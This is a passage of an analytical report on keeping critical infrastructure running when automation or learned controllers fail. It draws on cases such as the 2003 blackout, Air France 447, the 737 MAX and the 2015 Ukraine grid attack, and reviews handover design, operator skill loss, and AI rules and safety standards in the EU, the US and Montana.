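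An alarm screen with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the software has stopped. NERC criticises the operators for not recognising the failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* also blames the company for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked. The second criticism is more useful because software is much better than people at noticing that nothing has happened.

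If a control room normally receives ten alarms an hour at random times, the chance of a 30-minute silence is e^(−5), or less than 1%, so a program could sound a horn after a gap that long. A better method is to send a test alarm every minute and sound the horn when two in a row fail to arrive. With this method, FirstEnergy's staff would have known by about 14:17 that their alarms had stopped working. The program needs to run on its own small computer, because on the alarm server it would have failed along with the alarms.

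The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. BTW Media argues that blaming one defective program hides a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance and coordination, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. Working alarms would have given the operators time to respond, but the trees would still have been too close to the lines.

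### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died.

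A loud warning alerted the pilots to the disconnection at once, but they did not know the reason for it. According to BEA, the software had changed mode because of a check designed to catch faults such as icing in several speed tubes, but the pilots received no message explaining this. Instead, they got a list of consequences that included a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

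The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. Another warning tone sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. When the main stall warning began, neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either. By then the stall warning was starting and stopping, and he had missed the events that led to the stall.

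BEA found similar behaviour in other crews. Nearly all who heard a stall warning in comparable events considered it surprising and irrelevant, and none of the crews that lost their speed readings while cruising carried out the emergency manoeuvre. The Air France pilots had practised for lost speed readings a few months earlier, but their exercise did not include the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic.

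In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of manslaughter, three years after a lower court had acquitted them, as The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* reports. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. BEA lists the pilots' control inputs among the causes, but this does not contradict the ruling because BEA's investigations do not assign blame.

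The fault that disconnected the autopilot also took away the speed readings the pilots needed to fly without it. A water utility could have the same problem. If a pump controller hands over to an operator because its level sensor has failed, and the operator's screen relies on that sensor, the operator will not know the water level either. A simple gauge on the side of the tank would avoid this.

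### A cut-off switch on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one false reading could trigger it. Pilots could correct the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop it completely, pilots had to use two cut-out switches.

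The NTSB used preliminary accident reports to compare three flights with a faulty sensor. On the first, in October 2018, a Lion Air captain switched the system off with the cut-out. The problem returned almost immediately when the captain switched the system back on, so the captain switched it off again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. The crew never used the cut-out procedure, according to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*.

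In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-out to disable the automated system after it had twice commanded the nose down. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and the cut-out had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. They had to adjust the stabilizer by hand. AirlineRatings reports that this was impossible at their high speed, so they turned the system back on. It pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

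Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem readily and respond immediately, and on that basis it rated the hazard two levels below catastrophic. It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but without the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and pilots received alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

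Designers should test a cut-off under the conditions in which operators will need it, including every alarm that the fault would set off. The test should start from the state in which the automation would leave the system, and the cut-off should not disable the tools operators need for manual control. On a pump, for example, the switch that disconnects a learned controller should not also cut power to the manual start button.

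### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled communication devices at substations and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

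After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, the affected companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Operators essentially cut infected workstations and servers off from the grid (Insurance Journal, 2016). Staff also had to work at the substations, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, and crews closed the breakers by hand.

Manual restoration worked because the companies had kept manual controls when they added remote ones, and had staff who could reach the substations to operate them. The task also didn't require machine speed. The attack hit regional distribution while the national grid kept running, so crews had to reconnect customers but did not have to balance supply and demand second by second. A ten-minute delay at one substation did not make the next one harder to restore.

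The number of crews matters as much as their skill. At one company, the attack disconnected 30 substations. If a crew needs 40 minutes for each, including travel, ten crews can finish in two hours, but two crews would need ten hours. A company that reduces its field staff because remote control works well may lose the ability to recover quickly, even if it keeps every manual switch.

Operators also need to be able to run a system manually for a long time. Two months after the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, the affected companies were still running their networks under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS praise the Ukrainian response and recommend that other operators rehearse cutting off remote access and separating their control systems from other networks.

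### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. A 2025 Polish study compared examinations doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

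That is a relative fall of about a fifth, but the study could not show that AI caused it. It compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the difference. Sánchez therefore sees such results as a reason for further research.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

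| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, their detection rate was higher than at the start, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjustment for changes in their patients. For example, the share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer growths, had fallen from 26% to 15%. A change in the mix of patients could also produce an apparent loss in a before-and-after study.

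The Norwegian trial cannot rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations after the AI was removed. Several years of routine use might also have a larger effect than one phase of a trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

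These results are difficult to apply to control rooms. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel in every patient, much as an operator with an advisory tool still makes the decisions. An operator whose pumps run in closed loop gets no practice, so the loss of skill could be greater. However, a utility can schedule manual operation and simulator training. Comparable measurements for grid operators and air traffic controllers using AI are hard to find. The FAA and CAISO could collect them by testing staff without their AI tools before and after adoption.

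Skill loss is separate from overreliance, which can appear on the first day of use. Sánchez reviews experiments in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced people's accuracy in reading medical images, and one in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Making a handover work

Automation should fail obviously, as Bainbridge puts it, but a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the town draws 150 cubic metres an hour from the tank and the pump delivers 250, so the pump runs 60% of the time. If a pipe starts leaking 60 cubic metres an hour, the controller runs the pump 84% of the time and the water level still looks normal. Once the leak exceeds 100 cubic metres an hour, the pump runs continuously and the tank begins to empty. A display of the pump's running time, with an alarm at 75%, would expose the leak while the operator still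 had plenty of time to respond.

For a learned component, the screen could also show when the inputs were last updated, whether they resemble the training data, and how often the monitor has overruled the component. If the component hands control to an operator, the screen should show the reason first, then its consequences. The NTSB similarly recommends cockpit systems that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts arrive together.

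The transfer should be gradual when time allows. A controller that runs three pumping stations could sound a loud alarm to request a handover, then transfer one station at a time while simple fallback controllers control the others. The operator could use the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge mentions to study the recent levels and commands. The alarm has to come first because operators fail to notice a component that slowly gets worse without warning.

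Operators can practice manual control during ordinary work. Bainbridge suggests a short period of it in each shift. Half an hour in a 12-hour shift is about 4% of the time, and would give an operator who works 180 shifts a year 90 hours of practice. If manual control uses 10% more electricity, this adds about 0.4% to the electricity bill.

Staff also need simulator training, because running a plant under normal conditions does not prepare them to handle faults. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but staff need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. The exercises should include false readings and floods of alarms, which Air France's training and Boeing's tests left out. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends also teaching general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

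Minimum staffing should be based on how many people it takes to run a plant by hand, which can be far more than it takes to supervise one. One person may be able to supervise ten automated plants, but if a vendor's update stops all ten controllers, nine plants have nobody to run them. Running one plant by hand with two people around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than nine employees at 36 hours each. Even with enough trained people, manual operation may not meet demand that grew while software ran the plant.

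Asking operators to check every decision is a poor substitute for these measures. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### When people are too slow

Some processes move too fast to hand over to human operators, however well trained. Spain's grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first big loss of generation, and a data centre's backup has to respond within a fraction of a second.

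Bainbridge agrees, and recommends different responses for different speeds. The last row extends this approach to slower problems.

| Time before harm | First response | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Automatic | Investigate and restore service afterwards |
| Somewhat longer | Automatic, or a drilled manual action that buys time | Work out the cause once the process is stable |
| Several minutes | A person can shut the process down by hand | Diagnose first, then act |
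| Hours | People, with help from the automation | Plan, call in staff and decide what to restore first |

The fallback for the fastest failures has to be automatic, but people still have work to do afterwards. After the July 2026 disturbance in Virginia, automatic equipment handled the first seconds, and PJM's operators then needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. Similarly, a simple controller can hold the water level in a tank steady while an operator finds out why the learned controller failed and decides whether to trust it again.

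The time operators have to respond can also change. If a utility raises a tank's normal level to save electricity, the same fault may leave an operator two minutes instead of ten, which is too short for a manual response that used to work. An engineer should check the timing after any such change and add an automatic trip if people can no longer respond in time. Bainbridge advises against building a process at all if it can fail within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the harm would be unacceptable.

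## What laws and standards require

Operators with tight budgets may neglect backup tests, spare capacity and practice at manual control unless a rule requires them, and as of 5 December 2026 few rules did. Montana requires some operators to write a risk policy for AI that controls infrastructure. The European Union's stronger rules start to apply in December 2027. The most detailed advice is voluntary.

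### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from six allied countries published guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is not binding, and its disclaimer describes any action they take under it as voluntary.

The risk table lists dependence on AI, outputs that nobody can explain, and model drift, CISA's term for the loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift. The firmest entry, on reliability, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

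CISA also wants operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty pump, and a model flags 99% of faulty readings but also 1% of healthy ones. The model would raise about ten false alarms for every fault it detects, which a buyer told only that it was "99% accurate" would probably not expect.

To keep people involved, operators should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, and define safe operating limits. An advisory tool's recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about AI that acts directly, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or a separate sensor to create points where a person steps in. They ask operators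 to limit such control, not to rule it out, so the guidance is weaker than Utility Dive's summary, which described it as ensuring that AI can never take potentially dangerous actions without human oversight.

An AI system should also fail without disrupting critical operations. Operators should set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control, and plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA suggests contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the vendor to report signs that the AI can give bad advice.

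This is good advice, and close to what a careful engineer would do anyway, but it sets no time limit for the switch, no level of service afterwards and no schedule for testing it. Two utilities could both reasonably believe they had followed it, even if one had a fallback that could supply the whole town and the other had one that could supply only half.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

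Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 26, an operator with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, that postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The EU says it delayed the duties because the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that check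 compliance.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that even after December 2027, the Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. But those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining doesn't count as a significant design change, a private utility could install a learned controller in November 2027 and retrain it every month for years without coming under these rules.

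The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, so tools that only inform people or improve efficiency do not qualify. McCann FitzGerald lists the guidelines' examples of systems that do and do not qualify.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
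|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Traffic analysis that does not directly change the lights |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies in load distribution or grid stability | Demand forecasts, where other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Water and gas | AI used as a pressure sensor in a water system | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently |

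A learned pump controller is harder to classify. If a utility buys it to save electricity, the May draft would probably not treat it as a safety component, because its purpose is efficiency. But the July amendment adds that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a pump controller could well do so by flooding a street or leaving a town without water. The final guidelines, due by the end of 2026 according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), will need to reconcile the two.

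The Commission excludes the traffic-analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it. That becomes less true as a city comes to depend on the extra capacity, but the tool's declared purpose stays the same.

The guidelines also limit the infrastructure rules to operators that governments have designated as critical under a separate EU directive. The rules would therefore not apply if a vendor installed the same controller in hundreds of small towns whose operators were not designated, even though one bad update could stop all the controllers.

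### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally included a shutdown requirement that was closer to engineering practice than the EU's. The legislature removed most of that requirement before the bill became the *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

| | Bill as introduced | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls all or part of a critical facility | Only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
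| Switching off | Operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Harm from switching off | Operator must consider it, as appropriate, in a full shutdown | No requirement |
| Continuing without AI | Fallback and redundancy plan, with yearly review and testing | No requirement |
| Risk policy | Must include the fallback and the plan | Must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework |

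The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that removed the shutdown duty. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still summarises the act as requiring shutdowns, which was true of the original bill but not of the act. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change correctly.

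The act's remaining requirements are weak. It requires operators to write the policy after they deploy the system, but sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to write one. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as the policy. The act does not define "consequential decision", a phrase that other AI laws use for decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, so it is unclear whether starting a pump qualifies. An assistant that makes recommendations in natural language is exempt if its terms of use forbid unlawful content.

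The act may also make a shutdown rule harder to introduce later. It lets Montana's state and local governments restrict the use of computing only when necessary to serve a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final version lists writing a risk policy instead. Because the list is only illustrative, a town could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it would have to argue that the ability to shut down is a compelling interest, which the original bill stated explicitly.

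### How safety standards treat learned software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and the process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems builds on it. IEC 61508 is not legally binding by itself, but regulators and customers often require it. Engineers following it first define each safety function, such as closing a valve to reach a safe state, and then assign it one of four safety integrity levels. The failure limits for each level differ between functions that act on rare demands and functions that work continuously. The test lengths in the table come from the zero-failure bound and support only the weakest claim in each band.

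| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation | Failure-free time needed, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 342 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |
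| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,200 years |

For software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on development methods that become stricter at each higher level. Its numerical limits apply to random hardware failures. One method is to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it. A reviewer can trace "stop at 4 metres" to a line in a hand-written program, but not to a particular number in a neural network. The 2010 edition mentions AI only briefly, and lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

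The international standards bodies ISO and IEC tried to fill this gap with a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is in print but contains no requirements. It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a learned component that closes valves when it detects a burst main.
- AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function guards it, such as a learned pump controller with a float switch.
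- AI that helps to design a safety function, such as a coding agent that writes the program for a trip.

The float-switch arrangement is the easiest to certify because engineers can apply existing methods to the switch, but they still need to know how often the learned controller goes wrong. Suppose a town accepts one overflow in 1,000 years. If the controller would overfill the tank once every ten years without the switch, the switch can fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, which is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. If the controller would overfill the tank every year, the limit is once in 1,000, which is one level stricter.

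A successor, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on 11 April 2026. The guidance part again covers conventional safety functions that guard AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

### Aviation

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to civil aviation. The Commission must take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for this purpose. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the framework to each area of aviation.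 EASA expects to amend rules on air traffic management, controllers' licences and ground equipment, among others, so the requirements could eventually apply to ground planning tools as well as aircraft software.

In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which imposes no duties. It favours starting with low-risk uses, and it treats models that stay fixed in service separately from models that keep learning. That distinction is useful because engineers can at least build up a test record for a fixed model.

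### What a duty to stop leaves out

A stop function can comply with a rule and still leave the public without water. The table compares what the main laws and standards require with what operators need when they switch off a component.

| Instrument | Binding on 5 December 2026? | Way to stop or revert | Service without the component | Coordination with other operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | Recommended | Recommended, with no amount | No |
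| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2027 | Required | No amount set | No |
| Montana bill as introduced | Never became law | Would have been required | Plan and yearly test, with no amount | No |
| Montana act | Yes | No | No | No |
| IEC 61508 | Only through contracts or other rules | Required where a safety function depends on it | No | No |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the AI system to halt safely, but the AI is only part of the water system. A supplier can fit its pump controller with a stop button that leaves the pump off, and the town must then find another way to run the pump before its tank runs dry. The utility knows the size of the tank, but the supplier, who must design the stop, may not. Article 26 can likewise require a utility to suspend the controller, but does not ensure that anything is ready to replace it.

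The Montana bill came closest to dealing with capacity, since it would have required operators to test a plan for continuing without the AI. But it set no level of demand for the test, so an operator could have passed by running it when demand was low.

These laws and standards do not require coordination between operators. The data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid all had working protection, so requiring them to have it would not have helped. Regulators are only now starting to coordinate protection settings for large loads. CISA warns in its risk table that tighter coupling between automated actions can increase the risk of cascading failure, but its advice is mostly about what each operator should do in its own plant.

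### Guidance or binding tests

One argument for flexible guidance is that infrastructure varies widely. A rule that AI must stop when in doubt suits a train but could be disastrous for software that balances a power grid. CISA similarly notes that each sector has its own safety states and procedures. Technology also changes faster than law. The EU wrote binding duties before the standards existed and then had to postpone those duties by 16 months, while CISA and its partners published advice that operators could use the same day. A detailed rule may also lead operators to do only what it lists.

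One argument for mandatory rules is that voluntary guidance has a poor record when one party pays for safety and another benefits. Mandatory standards eventually replaced voluntary ride-through guidance for North American wind and solar plants. In Richmond, earlier reports on the water plant's batteries did not lead to routine tests, and more guidance probably wouldn't have either. Utility Dive reports that many water utilities have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff, so there may be nobody to object when an executive wants to adopt AI quickly.

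The two approaches are compatible, because a law can require a result and leave the method to engineers. For instance, it could require a water utility to run without its learned components for four hours a year at normal weekday demand, and to report whether it maintained supply. Plants might use a simple fallback controller or call in extra staff. Running the test when the reservoir is full would limit the harm if the test failed.

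Such a rule would be hardest on small utilities, but a state could run the tests for them. If each test takes a team two days, including preparation, two teams each working 200 days a year could test 200 utilities annually.

A yearly test would find a dead battery or a fallback that is too small, but it would provide little evidence about rare faults. Even ten passes in a row would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in four. A pass also shows only that the fallback can handle the demand on the day of the test, so the law could require a new test whenever peak demand has grown by, say, a tenth.
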